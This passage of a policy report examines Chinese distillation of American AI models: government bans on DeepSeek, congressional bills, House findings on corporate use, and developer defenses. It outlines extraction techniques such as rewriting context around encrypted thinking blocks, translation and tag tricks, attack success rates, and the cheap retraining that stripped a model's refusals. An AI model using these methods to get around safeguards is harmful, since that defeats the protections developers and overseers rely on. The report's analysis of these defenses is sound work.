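Most of these reasons apply to DeepSeek's own app and servers. An agency that ran a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own computers would not be sending prompts to China, so only the warning about the models themselves would clearly apply. The order still covers that agency, as well as other companies' products built on DeepSeek, so agencies may have to ask their software suppliers which models they use.

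An agency can ask CISA for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance, but it is unclear when that period began. The deadline would be September 22, four weeks before the public notice, if the period began on July 24, or December 19 if it began on October 20.

The order does not cover other Chinese models. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology (cited in the Reuters article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026).

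Several states acted long before the federal government. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek by executive action in early 2025, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on February 11, 2025, a year before Anthropic's first distillation report. His reasons were that the Chinese government might access user data and that studies had found security flaws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

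A device or network ban works best against DeepSeek's app, because administrators can block its installation and its connections to DeepSeek's servers. It is much less effective against a downloaded model, which someone could run on a personal laptop without creating any network traffic for the state to detect.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the federal ban from one company to all AI from "foreign adversaries", currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Republican Senator Rick Scott and Democratic Senator Gary Peters announced it on June 25, 2025, with members of the House committee on competition with China, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). The council that reviews federal suppliers would publish and update a list of AI from those countries, and federal agencies could not use anything on the list.

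MeriTalk reported that an agency would need approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget for an exemption. That would probably be slower than asking CISA, which agencies can do under the DeepSeek order. When he introduced the bill, John Moolenaar, one of the House sponsors, accused the Chinese Communist Party of stealing technology. But a model would go on the list because of its origin, whether or not it was built with stolen technology.

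The bill has made little visible progress. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* lists no House action after the bill was introduced. In August, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) included only one enacted AI law, which was not this bill. If Congress passed the bill, the council would have 60 days to draw up the first list.

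A narrower Senate bill, S. 765, would have the Office of Management and Budget write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. That wording might not cover an American product containing a DeepSeek model, which the Homeland Security order does cover.

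### What the House committees found

Government bans don't affect most American companies that use Chinese models. The two House committees that published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, 2026, had begun investigating such companies in April. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July.

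Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. The House Homeland Security Committee says they also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Three companies are too few to establish how common such use is, and the committees call them illustrative. Some of the frontier developers they consulted probably also sell models that compete with those under investigation.

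Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". That may also be true, because the committees did not say what share of Airbnb's total AI activity these figures represent.

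DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into use that met its test for "non-trivial" deployment, at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. The combined minimum is low:

25 × $5,000 = $125,000

The actual total could be far higher, but the number of families doesn't show that DoorDash depends on them. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, although replacing one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months.

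Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That makes adoption hard to track through spending. It also weakens the case for usage bans as a penalty for distillation, because Alibaba would lose no current sales if Airbnb stopped using Qwen. But the committees found that Chinese developers have begun to earn money from their open-weight models, and that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ban could therefore cost developers more in the future.

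The committees reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year from the leading website for open-weight models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company may download the same model many times or serve millions of customers from a single copy. However, usage data from OpenRouter also showed that the three most popular models there in October were Chinese.

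The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and almost as good as the leading closed ones. Bot Mutiny reported that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

The committees cited two security findings that support different kinds of rules. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a reason to treat Chinese models differently. In a separate test, people retrained Zhipu's newest model for an estimated $4,400, reducing its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Anyone with a model's parameters can try this, so the second finding is a concern about powerful open-weight models from any country.

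The committees' 12 recommendations fall into five groups:

- building American open-weight models that can compete on price and performance
- tracking which models American companies and agencies use
- sharing threat information and strengthening defenses
- imposing costs on illicit extraction
- setting lasting rules and working with allies

Only the fourth group is specifically about punishing distillation. The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of government systems and the work of federal contractors, with waivers only in limited cases, and would bar them from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Nothing in the coverage by Bot Mutiny or IANS suggests that they proposed banning private companies like Airbnb from using these models.

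The chairmen compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. Chinese models would be easier to replace than that equipment, at least for DoorDash, which could swap most of its models quickly. But they may be harder to find, because they are files on servers rather than radios on towers.

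### From Kimi to Composer 2

Anysphere, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 from one of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models and sold it inside Cursor. The connection with Moonshot became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere.

If the September advisory is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to develop its Kimi models, the American product Composer 2 may have some of the abilities Moonshot took from those American models. It is unknown how much of Composer 2 comes from this distillation. Moonshot also did its own research, and Anysphere added its own training.

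If the US government ordered the removal of the original Kimi model, American websites and cloud platforms could delete their copies, but people who had already downloaded it would keep theirs. A downloaded model is a file of numbers that needs no connection to Moonshot, so no one could shut down every copy remotely, and officials would have to find each one.

Officials would then have to decide whether to remove Composer 2 as well. Anysphere's version of Kimi has a different name and different parameters, but it still contains much of what Kimi learned. If officials removed Composer 2, they would also need to consider any model that another company had trained on its answers. They would probably exempt ordinary programs written with Cursor, which contain no part of the model.

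The Homeland Security order doesn't apply to Composer 2 because its base model came from Moonshot, but it would apply if Anysphere had started with a DeepSeek model. The No Adversarial AI Act might apply, depending on whether a model that an American company finished still counts as one developed in China.

### Disclosing a model's origin

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. AsiaOne's version describes the idea as a "name and shame" campaign that would discourage use without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

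A notice on Airbnb's website would be easy to publish, but customers might not learn much from it, because the same wording could describe both an app that sends personal data to China and a Qwen model isolated on American servers. Moolenaar supports disclosure partly because he thinks even the isolated model carries risks. The Chinese embassy objected to politicizing technology and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

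Officials would also need to decide when a modified model stops counting as Chinese. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. If retraining exempted a model from disclosure, Anysphere could probably claim the same exemption for Composer 2. If it didn't, a company might have to disclose that its model was derived from a Chinese one several versions back.

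The House chairmen propose a more detailed system. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models in a product, and a provenance standard would set out how to document where each came from. A federal contractor using Cursor could then look up Composer 2, see that it is built on a Moonshot model, and decide whether the contract allowed it. The system would fail if any supplier in the chain lied about a model's origin or did not know it.

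Moonshot's rule that large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" was a simple version of this requirement. Whether the rule applied to Anysphere depends on the license of the version it used and the size of its business.

Neither kind of disclosure would necessarily reveal distillation. A bill of materials could trace Composer 2 to Kimi, but it would list Claude as one of Kimi's teachers only if Moonshot admitted this or the standard allowed entries based on someone else's accusation. Disclosure is therefore better for telling customers where a model came from than for penalizing how its developer trained it.

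### Whether to ban Chinese open-weight models

The idea of a general ban gained attention in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or remove them from American infrastructure, mainly because of security risks, and also cites the theft of American technology. The other, which includes software engineers who rely on these models, objects to the cost of restrictions and says Chinese developers have done nothing wrong.

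The best argument for a ban is that companies may not consider risks that fall on other people. Bot Mutiny reported that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects businesses and utilities to ignore security to lower their initial costs. A water company, for example, would save money by using a cheap model, but its customers would bear much of the harm if the model failed. This is a strong reason for rules on critical infrastructure, but a weaker one for stopping a restaurant from using Qwen to write menus.

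Jensen Huang, then chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia, became the best-known opponent of a ban on Chinese open models. He argued that American companies should remain free to use them (Liang, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*, 2026). He also warned that restricting open-weight models could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few companies with closed models (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026).

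The cybersecurity argument is plausible because defenders can inspect an open-weight model and run it without sending private data to anyone else, but attackers get the same access. The House chairmen cite recent breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have taken that model away from the attacker, who could have kept a copy.

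In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. The signatories included chipmakers, cloud operators, software companies and venture funds. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and lower model prices could leave those customers with more to spend on hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying for tighter controls (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*), and a ban would remove some of their cheapest competitors. But a ban could also help Nvidia, because its own open-weight models, Nemotron, would face less competition.

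Smaller developers have more to lose than a company like DoorDash, which can test many alternatives. A startup that has built its only product on Kimi might have to retrain and retest it on another model, or pay for a closed one. A group representing smaller technology companies urged Trump not to ban Chinese open models. American open-weight alternatives exist, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam, but the committees' finding about price and performance suggests many users would get worse value from them.

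Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and said such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but American developers raise the same concern about costs.

Fedasiuk's alternative, sanctions for fraud, would spare Chinese developers who had not attacked anyone and let Americans keep using their models.

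By late November, the administration had not restricted private use of Chinese models. *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* (Bell, 2026) reported that Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12. The scandal surrounding him had added to calls in Washington for a tougher China policy.

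## Whether the measures have reduced extraction

Developers have made it much harder to extract reasoning traces from their newest models, at least with the methods they have tested. The evidence that Chinese companies now collect less output from American models overall is weaker, because only the American developers can count it and their published figures measure different things. Researchers also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, so it is unclear how much a reduction would slow the Chinese companies.

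### Anthropic's new controls

The 90 to 99 percent cut in harvested data that Anthropic announced on October 12, 2026, rests on what the company called early evidence.

Most of the new methods protect Claude's reasoning rather than its answers. According to an Anthropic help page, API customers receive the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". Customers can't read these blocks, but their software sends them back with the next message so that Claude has the full context. A distiller could save a block, rewrite the conversation around it, and try to get Claude to repeat the block's contents.

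Preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced for accounts created after August 31, stops users from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a thinking block. The API returns an error if they try. Wallstreetcn reported that older Claude models also can no longer read newer models' reasoning. This change is presumably meant to stop distillers from taking that reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards.

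Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language and requests to write it inside particular tags. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, a rate close to that of its safeguards against bioweapons work.

These controls inconvenience honest developers too. Some had to update their software, for example because it edited old messages to shorten long conversations. They can avoid the resulting error by removing the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then continues without that reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the classifier can block legitimate requests and that Anthropic can charge for them. At a false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent,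 a developer that sends a million requests a month could pay for almost 1,000 that Claude never answered.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million, or less if many were input tokens. The company acknowledges that developers have a financial reason to do nothing, because defenses are expensive and distillers pay for what they use.

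### What the 90 to 99 percent covers

Anthropic estimated that the number of reasoning tokens distillers were extracting on its own platform was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is a narrower measure than Anthropic's phrase "data harvested" suggests. The range is also wide, leaving distillers with anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of their former supply.

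Distillers can still collect Claude's answers, code and use of tools. Anthropic's figure would fall if the replies no longer revealed the reasoning, even if distillers sent as many requests as before. Its February and September reports counted exchanges, so the October reduction can't be applied to those totals.

The benefit of hiding a model's reasoning depends on how much the reasoning adds to the answers as training data. Anthropic trained one student model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and the second scored 71.8 percent, a difference of 43 problems. The summaries may still have been valuable. If both students had started at 60 percent, for example, the summaries would have added 11.8 points and the full reasoning 20.4.

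The protection from withholding reasoning also varies by subject. When researchers distilled a small Qwen model from a larger one, removing the reasoning cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but did not affect its code generation. The coding test used short exercises, while SWE-bench Verified involves finding and fixing faults in large projects. This difference may explain why reasoning mattered more in Anthropic's experiment.

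Anthropic's estimate covers only the distillers it has identified. Imagine that distillers were extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month and that Anthropic recognized 80 billion of them. If the recognized part fell by 95 percent, to 4 billion, and the rest stayed the same, the new total would be:

4 billion + 20 billion = 24 billion tokens

The real reduction would be 76 percent, from 100 billion tokens a month to 24 billion. If the distillers also began taking 30 billion tokens a month from another developer, their total would be 54 billion, a reduction of only 46 percent. The true figure may be closer to Anthropic's, because preserved thinking also restricts new accounts that nobody suspects. But it could be further away if the remaining distillers are the best at avoiding detection.

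Zhipu's switch to less protected models is some evidence that such displacement happens. The estimate also doesn't cover purchases like SenseTime's, because Anthropic can observe only an ordinary user, not the distiller.

Preserved thinking had been in force for six weeks when Anthropic published its results. According to Radar Digital, the company acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. *The Distillation Game* (2026), a paper on attacks and defenses, concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop and that researchers should test defenses against opponents who adapt to them.

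### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (DoNews, 2026) reports that success in extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent in tests with six attacking models.

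These are large improvements, but a serious weakness can remain even when the average success rate is low. A rate of 0.2 percent could mean that every technique works once in 500 tries, or that one technique in 500 works every time. The second is much worse for OpenAI, because a distiller that found the working technique could use it for a whole campaign. One Chinese company tried more than 12,000 different techniques against Claude. If one in 500 worked, it would have found about 24. Usage limits and quick bans make such a search harder, but a distiller can divide the search among many accounts.

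DoNews reported that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. That number is hard to interpret because it would be high if OpenAI caught distillers quickly, but also if distillers could easily replace banned accounts.

### More extraction or better detection

The exchanges Anthropic has reported rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. The increase could come from more extraction, better detection, or both:

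reported exchanges = actual exchanges × share detected

Two invented cases produce exactly the same reports.

| Assumption | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic always detects half | 32 million actual exchanges | 380 million actual exchanges |
| There are always 200 million exchanges | Anthropic detects 8 percent | Anthropic detects 95 percent |

Better detection probably explains part of the increase. Toner told the Senate in April that AI companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had had "mixed success" but were improving. The two reports also cover different periods and different numbers of companies.

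The September totals can't be used to judge the new defenses, because the dated campaigns in them ended in July, before preserved thinking began. They do show that earlier measures did not prevent extraction on a very large scale. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies since September 2025 and had begun asking some customers for ID in April, but Alibaba still generated over 151 million exchanges between May and July by Anthropic's count. The bans and checks may have kept that number from being higher.

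Public reports also lag behind the activity they describe. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption. The earliest activity in the report took place in the first week of July. If few new campaigns come to light this winter, that may be because developers are still investigating them. Because the activity began in July, Anthropic's restriction of August 31 could not have driven these operators to OpenAI.

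### Tom Uren's case that the market will adapt

In July, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that the gray market for American models would survive attempts to stop distillation. Suppliers in this market help customers get around almost every obstacle. Some sell foreign phone numbers for verification codes, and others arrange payment or forge IDs. If a forged ID isn't enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the identity check in person.

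Ordinary customers pay for most of this trade, so distillers benefit from it without having to keep it going. Uren therefore expects the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks the government restrictions that briefly took Claude Fable offline would probably have prevented distillation, but only because nobody could use the model. He thinks action against particular companies is more likely to deter distillers, but doubts that the Trump administration would risk its relations with China by taking it.

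His argument is persuasive about account bans, since Alibaba's operators moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. It is weaker about the defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later, because a reseller with new accounts or borrowed passports still can't provide reasoning that Claude no longer reveals. The market could keep growing while the material it supplies becomes less useful for training. However, distillers could move to whichever developer's models reveal the most.

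### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Even a lasting reduction would matter little if Chinese developers could do nearly as well without American outputs. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work. Anthropic wrote more cautiously in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it supports chip export controls and was rebutting the idea that China's progress proves the controls have failed.

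Lambert, writing on Interconnects, considers the benefits of distillation very uneven. A company without its own way to train a particular skill can improve enormously by distilling from the leader in that area. In other cases, a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. He would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, and he credits them with excellent reinforcement learning systems. Fedasiuk similarly thinks R1's efficiency came mainly from DeepSeek's own research.

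Lambert and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to. A large improvement in coding agents could be a significant part of a Chinese model's progress even if its developer did most of the other work. Lambert's view is harder to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core.

Part of Lambert's case has weakened since he made it in February. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but Anthropic later counted 12.1 million in 14 days of July. With his own assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that comes to:

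12.1 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 121 to 303 billion tokens

The result is 6 to 15 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, and Lambert thought a tenfold increase in that dataset would be reasonable. But DeepSeek was relaying its customers' requests, so many of the exchanges may have been shorter or less useful than ones it designed for training.

Lambert's point that a student must generate its own attempts in reinforcement learning has held up better, but a teacher can still help with the rest of the process. According to Anthropic, some distillers try to have Claude write tens of thousands of unique tasks for their models to practice on. O'Shei describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which students given exact reasoning traces still outperformed those given summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning, though more might have narrowed the gap.

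Comparing finished models does not show whether extraction has fallen either. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from Opus. A Chinese model could therefore match or beat an American one and still have learned a great deal from it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

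Anthropic could run its current detectors on any older logs it still holds to find out how much of the increase in reported campaigns came from better detection. If the detectors found far more than 16 million exchanges in the period covered by the February report, extraction would have grown less than the published totals suggest. Anthropic could also pay testers to collect a known number of outputs through transfer stations without telling its investigators. If the investigators found 60 percent of that traffic, for instance, the company would have a rough detection rate for similar campaigns.

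To measure displacement, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the cloud platforms would need to publish monthly totals using the same definition, starting before August 31. A fall at Anthropic with no rise elsewhere would suggest that the defenses had reduced extraction overall. Gray-market prices could provide independent evidence. If preserved thinking works, accounts opened before the cutoff should cost more than new ones, as long as the older accounts can still edit earlier context.

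Purchases are harder to track, because only the buyers and vendors know how many transcripts are sold. Investigators with the power to demand sales records, at least from vendors in the United States, would learn more than they could from any analysis of API traffic.

Researchers could investigate the dispute over Chinese progress by training several copies of the same open model with different amounts of Claude's output, from none to the volumes in Anthropic's reports, and then giving each copy the same full course of reinforcement learning. Anthropic would have to permit the experiment. Similar final scores would support Lambert's view, while a large and lasting gap would support Anthropic's.

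The next Chinese releases will be a less reliable test. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, the new defenses should slow the companies that relied on it, but the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips could slow them too. A company that lost access to Claude's reasoning but kept its chips would provide better evidence.

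## Costs to competition, research and ordinary customers

Nobody yet knows how much the measures against distillation have slowed Chinese developers, but the measures already affect people outside the dispute. Complaints have come from American startups, academics who train small models, researchers who test large ones, and customers who face restrictions because of their employer or nationality.

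### Clauses that resemble non-compete agreements

The legal force of clauses that forbid customers to train competing models is already in doubt. Critics compare these clauses to non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. Their argument has three premises: the clauses restrict competition, the developers have enough market power for this to matter, and no legitimate purpose justifies the restriction.

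Some providers' clauses are more like non-competes than others. OpenAI's lets a customer build a rival model as long as the customer doesn't use OpenAI's outputs to do it. Anthropic's also covers competing products and services. Read literally, Anthropic's clause would stop a startup from using Claude to fix bugs in a rival product, even if the startup never saved an answer for training. That is closer to a true non-compete, and it becomes more of a burden as programmers rely more on AI.

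OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have some version of a clause against using their models' outputs to build competing models, so a startup that dislikes the restriction can't avoid it by switching among them. US antitrust law generally lets companies adopt similar terms without agreeing to do so. A startup would also struggle to argue that a frontier model is an "essential facility" that its owner must share. Henderson and Lemley cite the case of hiQ, a data company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles and made an essential-facility argument when LinkedIn tried to stop it. The trial court found the argument implausible.

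Henderson and Lemley think challenges to particular conditions are more likely to succeed. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a software company had misused its copyright by including a 99-year ban on competing products in its license. The doctrine of copyright misuse limits what copyright owners can demand, so AI developers might escape it because they probably have no copyright in their models' outputs.

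A distinction drawn by Lemley and the law professor Matthew Wansley may be more useful here. They argue that a technology monopolist should be able to refuse to serve direct competitors in its main market, but not companies that compete with it in a downstream market. By that test, even a dominant Anthropic could refuse to help train a rival language model, but it would have trouble justifying a ban on a coding tool that runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code.

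Startups that build products on another company's model have some reason to worry about losing access. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. The reported reason was the possible sale, not distillation, but a broad ban on competing products gives suppliers another ground for cutting off customers.

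Developers can reply to the third premise that the clauses let them sell to almost everyone. Without any protection against copying, they might charge more, hide more of each answer, or keep their best models off the API. This is a reasonable defense of a ban on training with outputs, but it doesn't explain why a customer shouldn't use Claude to write ordinary code for a competing product.

No US agency appears to have taken a position on the clauses. FTC staff warned about non-competes in an older post on generative AI, but they meant agreements that lock in scarce engineers. More recently, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration criticized the exemption request in October, according to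 the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Both remarks concerned agreements to slow AI development, so they show that officials are suspicious of the leading developers but give little indication of how those officials would treat a ban on training.

Japan's competition agency has identified access restrictions as a potential antitrust problem in generative AI, according to Clifford Chance's *JFTC Publishes Interim Report on Generative AI, Identifying Potential Antitrust Issues* (2025). Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that US antitrust law is unlikely to stop a provider from disadvantaging customers that compete with it, and suggests banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. A developer could still refuse to serve distillers under such a rule, but it would have to hold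 partners and rivals to the same standard.

### What a strict rule would mean for open models

American nonprofits, companies and universities also train models on other models' outputs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that he and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI distilled their Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. He says Nvidia relied on Chinese open-weight models for much of the training of its latest Nemotron models, which come with open post-training datasets.

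The effect of a strict rule on these developers would depend on what it prohibited.

| Possible rule | Olmo | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| No training on closed models' outputs without the owner's permission | Would have to drop its closed teachers or get permission | Little effect on the Chinese open-weight teachers |
| No use of Chinese models or their outputs | Would lose any Chinese teachers | Would lose many of its teachers |
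| No use of models whose developers distilled illicitly | Would need to know how each teacher's developer trained it | Same problem, but more exposed |

None of these is current US law. H.R. 8283 would penalize only foreign offenders, but American researchers' contracts already impose the first rule. Lambert says developers have mostly not enforced those terms, and that before the Chinese cases he knew of only one prominent instance of a company losing access. Researchers have therefore relied on developers' tolerance, which could end if distillation became a national security offense.

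Tracing the origin of training data would be difficult too. In an example from Lambert, researchers use GPT to produce a first batch of examples and train a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text. They run that model on a large collection of documents, then train a new language model on the results. Lambert asks whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT. The small model was trained to transcribe using GPT's examples, but people wrote most of the text used to train the final model. A rule covering every indirect use of a closed model's outputs would apply to this project, even though it copies very little of GPT's ability.

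Lambert worries about legal uncertainty and paperwork that a small project can't manage, though he accepts that no bill will ban open models outright. He thinks that if Chinese models disappeared from the American market, building widely adopted replacements would take more than six months, and many researchers would meanwhile move to closed platforms or other subjects.

Developers of closed models can fairly reply that they never agreed to help build other people's models, even for worthwhile projects. They could answer much of the objection by giving universities written permission to train on a limited volume of outputs. This would be safer for researchers than relying on developers not to enforce their terms.

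### Gurley's defense of open models

Venture investor Bill Gurley made a broader argument about competition in a July opinion piece for the Washington Post, which Fedasiuk summarizes and OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* excerpts. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion. He argued that those valuations depended on very high profit margins, and that free models were the fastest-growing threat to those margins. He considered releasing a model openly a normal business strategy with three decades of success in software, and said it was a "category error" to treat open release as a danger that needs a license.

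Open-weight models are much cheaper than the leading closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a general capability index and cost 60 percent as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have saved consumers $25 billion. Both organizations have an interest in open models, because a16z invests in AI companies and Mozilla develops open-source software.

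Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers in July about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspected them of using regulation to protect their business. The companies' positions soon diverged. OpenAI and Google signed the open letter in favor of open weights the day after its release, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic didn't sign, but it published a statement opposing a ban on open weights and asking instead for chip export controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

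The main economic reply to Gurley is that AI models differ from most open-source software because training them is so expensive. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the claims about distillation hold, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Just Security similarly argues that Chinese developers who extract capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work weaken the economic basis of American leadership.

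A made-up example shows how much timing matters. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on a model and earns a margin of $40 million a month from it for a year. A cheaper rival cuts that margin in half when it appears. If the rival arrives after four months, roughly the lag that Mozilla estimates between closed and open models, the developer earns:

4 × $40 million + 8 × $20 million = $320 million

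If the rival takes eight months, the developer earns:

8 × $40 million + 4 × $20 million = $400 million

The extra four months raise the developer's profit from $20 million to $100 million, so measures that only delay copying could still protect investment. But the developer would lose just as much to a rival that did all its own research, a kind of rival that competition policy normally encourages. The investment argument justifies action against distillation only to the extent that distillation, rather than independent work, shortens the lag.

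Lambert also reports a counterargument from Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. If Chinese companies depend on distillation to stay close to the frontier, they may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would then help American companies in the short term but strengthen their competitors later. This is speculative, and the Chinese developers' own research suggests they are already learning both from distillation and from their own work.

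Developers have a security argument against distillation that doesn't depend on their profits. The Frontier Model Forum points out in an issue brief that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures, and Just Security adds that those capabilities may reach China's military. These are good reasons to act against covert extraction of dangerous skills, but weaker reasons to restrict open models in general. Such restrictions would miss distilled models that are closed and would cover open models that developers built without distillation. Anthropic's proposed safety tests would address a model's capabilities however the developer obtained them.

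Gurley defends giving models away, but a company can do that without opening thousands of accounts under false names. Punishing that fraud would still leave honest open-weight developers free to undercut Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Safety research and outside audits

Independent researchers test commercial models for bias, security flaws and dangerous abilities. This work can look a lot like distillation to a monitoring system, because an auditor might open a new account, send thousands of similar prompts, try to get around the safeguards, and save every answer.

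Hiding a model's reasoning withholds evidence that some auditors need. A researcher who wants to know whether a model considered deceiving its user may need the full reasoning, because a summary can leave out the relevant sentence. Anthropic's limits on editing earlier context also complicate experiments in which researchers change one message and see how the model's reasoning changes. Researchers can study visible reasoning in open-weight models, but that won't reveal why Claude made a particular decision.

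Secretly degraded answers, which NSA, CISA and FBI recommended for suspected distillers, could be worse for research than an outright ban. Imagine an auditor who asks a model 1,000 questions. The model gets 80 percent right until the provider mistakes the auditor for a distiller after 400 questions, and then quietly reduces the accuracy to 60 percent. The measured score is:

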